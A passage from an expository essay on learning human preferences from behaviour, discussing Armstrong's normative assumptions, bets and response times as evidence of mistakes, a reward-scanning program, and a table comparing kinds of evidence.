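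Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, as they would at home, and step in front of a car coming from the right. The visitors clearly did not want to be hit, but the analyst still has to decide which failures of attention or memory are serious enough to justify discarding a choice.

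Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use bets to identify mistaken beliefs. If a fair coin has just landed heads five times and someone would rather win a prize on tails than the same prize on heads, they apparently think tails is now more likely, which is false. This inference assumes that the person cares about the prize and not about which side the coin lands on. We could similarly offer drivers a prize for guessing whether there is ice on the bridge. A driver who bets against ice on an icy morning has probably not noticed it. No bet of this kind would show that discounting by half is a mistake, because the discounter isn't wrong about any fact about the world.

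Response times are another possible sign of a mistake. Echenique and colleagues cite work by Ariel Rubinstein that uses them to distinguish deliberate answers from errors. But a quick answer can come from a strong preference rather than carelessness. In the drift diffusion model, a person with boundaries at 0.5 and a drift of 4, which represents a stronger preference, decides in half the time of the person with a drift of 0.5.

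### Normative assumptions

An analyst needs normative assumptions to choose between planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that people are at least weakly rational and that anchoring is a bias.

An assumption that picks out human wants may not need to be as complicated as the wants themselves. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* gives an example of a simple assumption for agents whose code we can read. A short program scans the agent's code for a part that turns any history of events into a number, and for a second part that takes the first part and a history and returns an action. It also checks that the agent always acts by running the second part on the first. If all these conditions hold, it reports the first part as the agent's reward. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero.

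The scanning program stays the same length even if the reward it finds is a billion lines long. It will not work on every agent, because no program can check such properties for all possible code. On a human brain, it would return zero. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated version suited to people, which could contain many assumptions about how people work.

Even for simple agents, the assumption needs more care. Suppose a navigation program stores the minutes each route takes and picks the route with the fewest. The scanner would find a part that produces numbers and a part that uses them to choose, and would report that the program wants long journeys. We could add a rule that reverses the sign unless the agent tends to choose higher numbers, but this short rule is the familiar assumption that agents mostly pursue what they want.

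*Learning human preferences: black-box, white-box, and structured white-box access* argues more generally that even a complete diagram of an agent's workings would not show which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. If two modules both receive observations and both feed into the choice of action, we could call either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences". We can narrow the options by requiring that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises. A commenter asks what happens if no module corresponds to preferences because they exist only in an onlooker's description of the agent. Armstrong agrees that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thinks some interpretations may be more natural than others.

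Better evidence can answer factual questions about the planner, such as whether the driver saw the ice, how far ahead a patient looks in a board game, and whether a person would regret a choice next week. A different kind of question is whether an assistant should give the discounter the good worth 3 on arrival or the alternative worth 2 that the discounter prefers when choosing. The answer depends on which description of the person counts as what they want. Even if a perfect brain scan showed that the value of the later good halves with each step of delay, it would not show whether the halving belongs in the planner, as a bias to correct, or in the reward, as a preference to respect.

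The table compares the kinds of outside evidence, including the known-reward tasks.

| Evidence | Rival planners it can exclude | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Known-reward tasks | The negated planner; patience or discounting, if payoffs and delays vary | People want what the task pays, and plan the same way elsewhere |
| Inner workings of a program | A planner that makes the same choices from opposite wants | The variables mean what the analyst thinks they mean |
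| Selective influence | The patient planner, if its fitted values change when only the delay does | The experimenter has changed only one thing |
| Response times | A cautious planner with weak preferences, or a hasty one with strong preferences | Decisions follow a known process, such as drift diffusion |
| Gaze and mouse movements | A planner that overlooks the ice, if the driver looks at it | People take into account what they look at |
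| Brain damage | A planner with equal foresight for patients and healthy people | The damage has not changed how much patients want to win |
| Bets on facts | A planner with correct beliefs | People care about the prize and not about the event |
| People's own judgements | The negated planner; a planner that treats an admitted slip as intended | People answer sincerely, know their own minds, and would not answer differently if asked another way |
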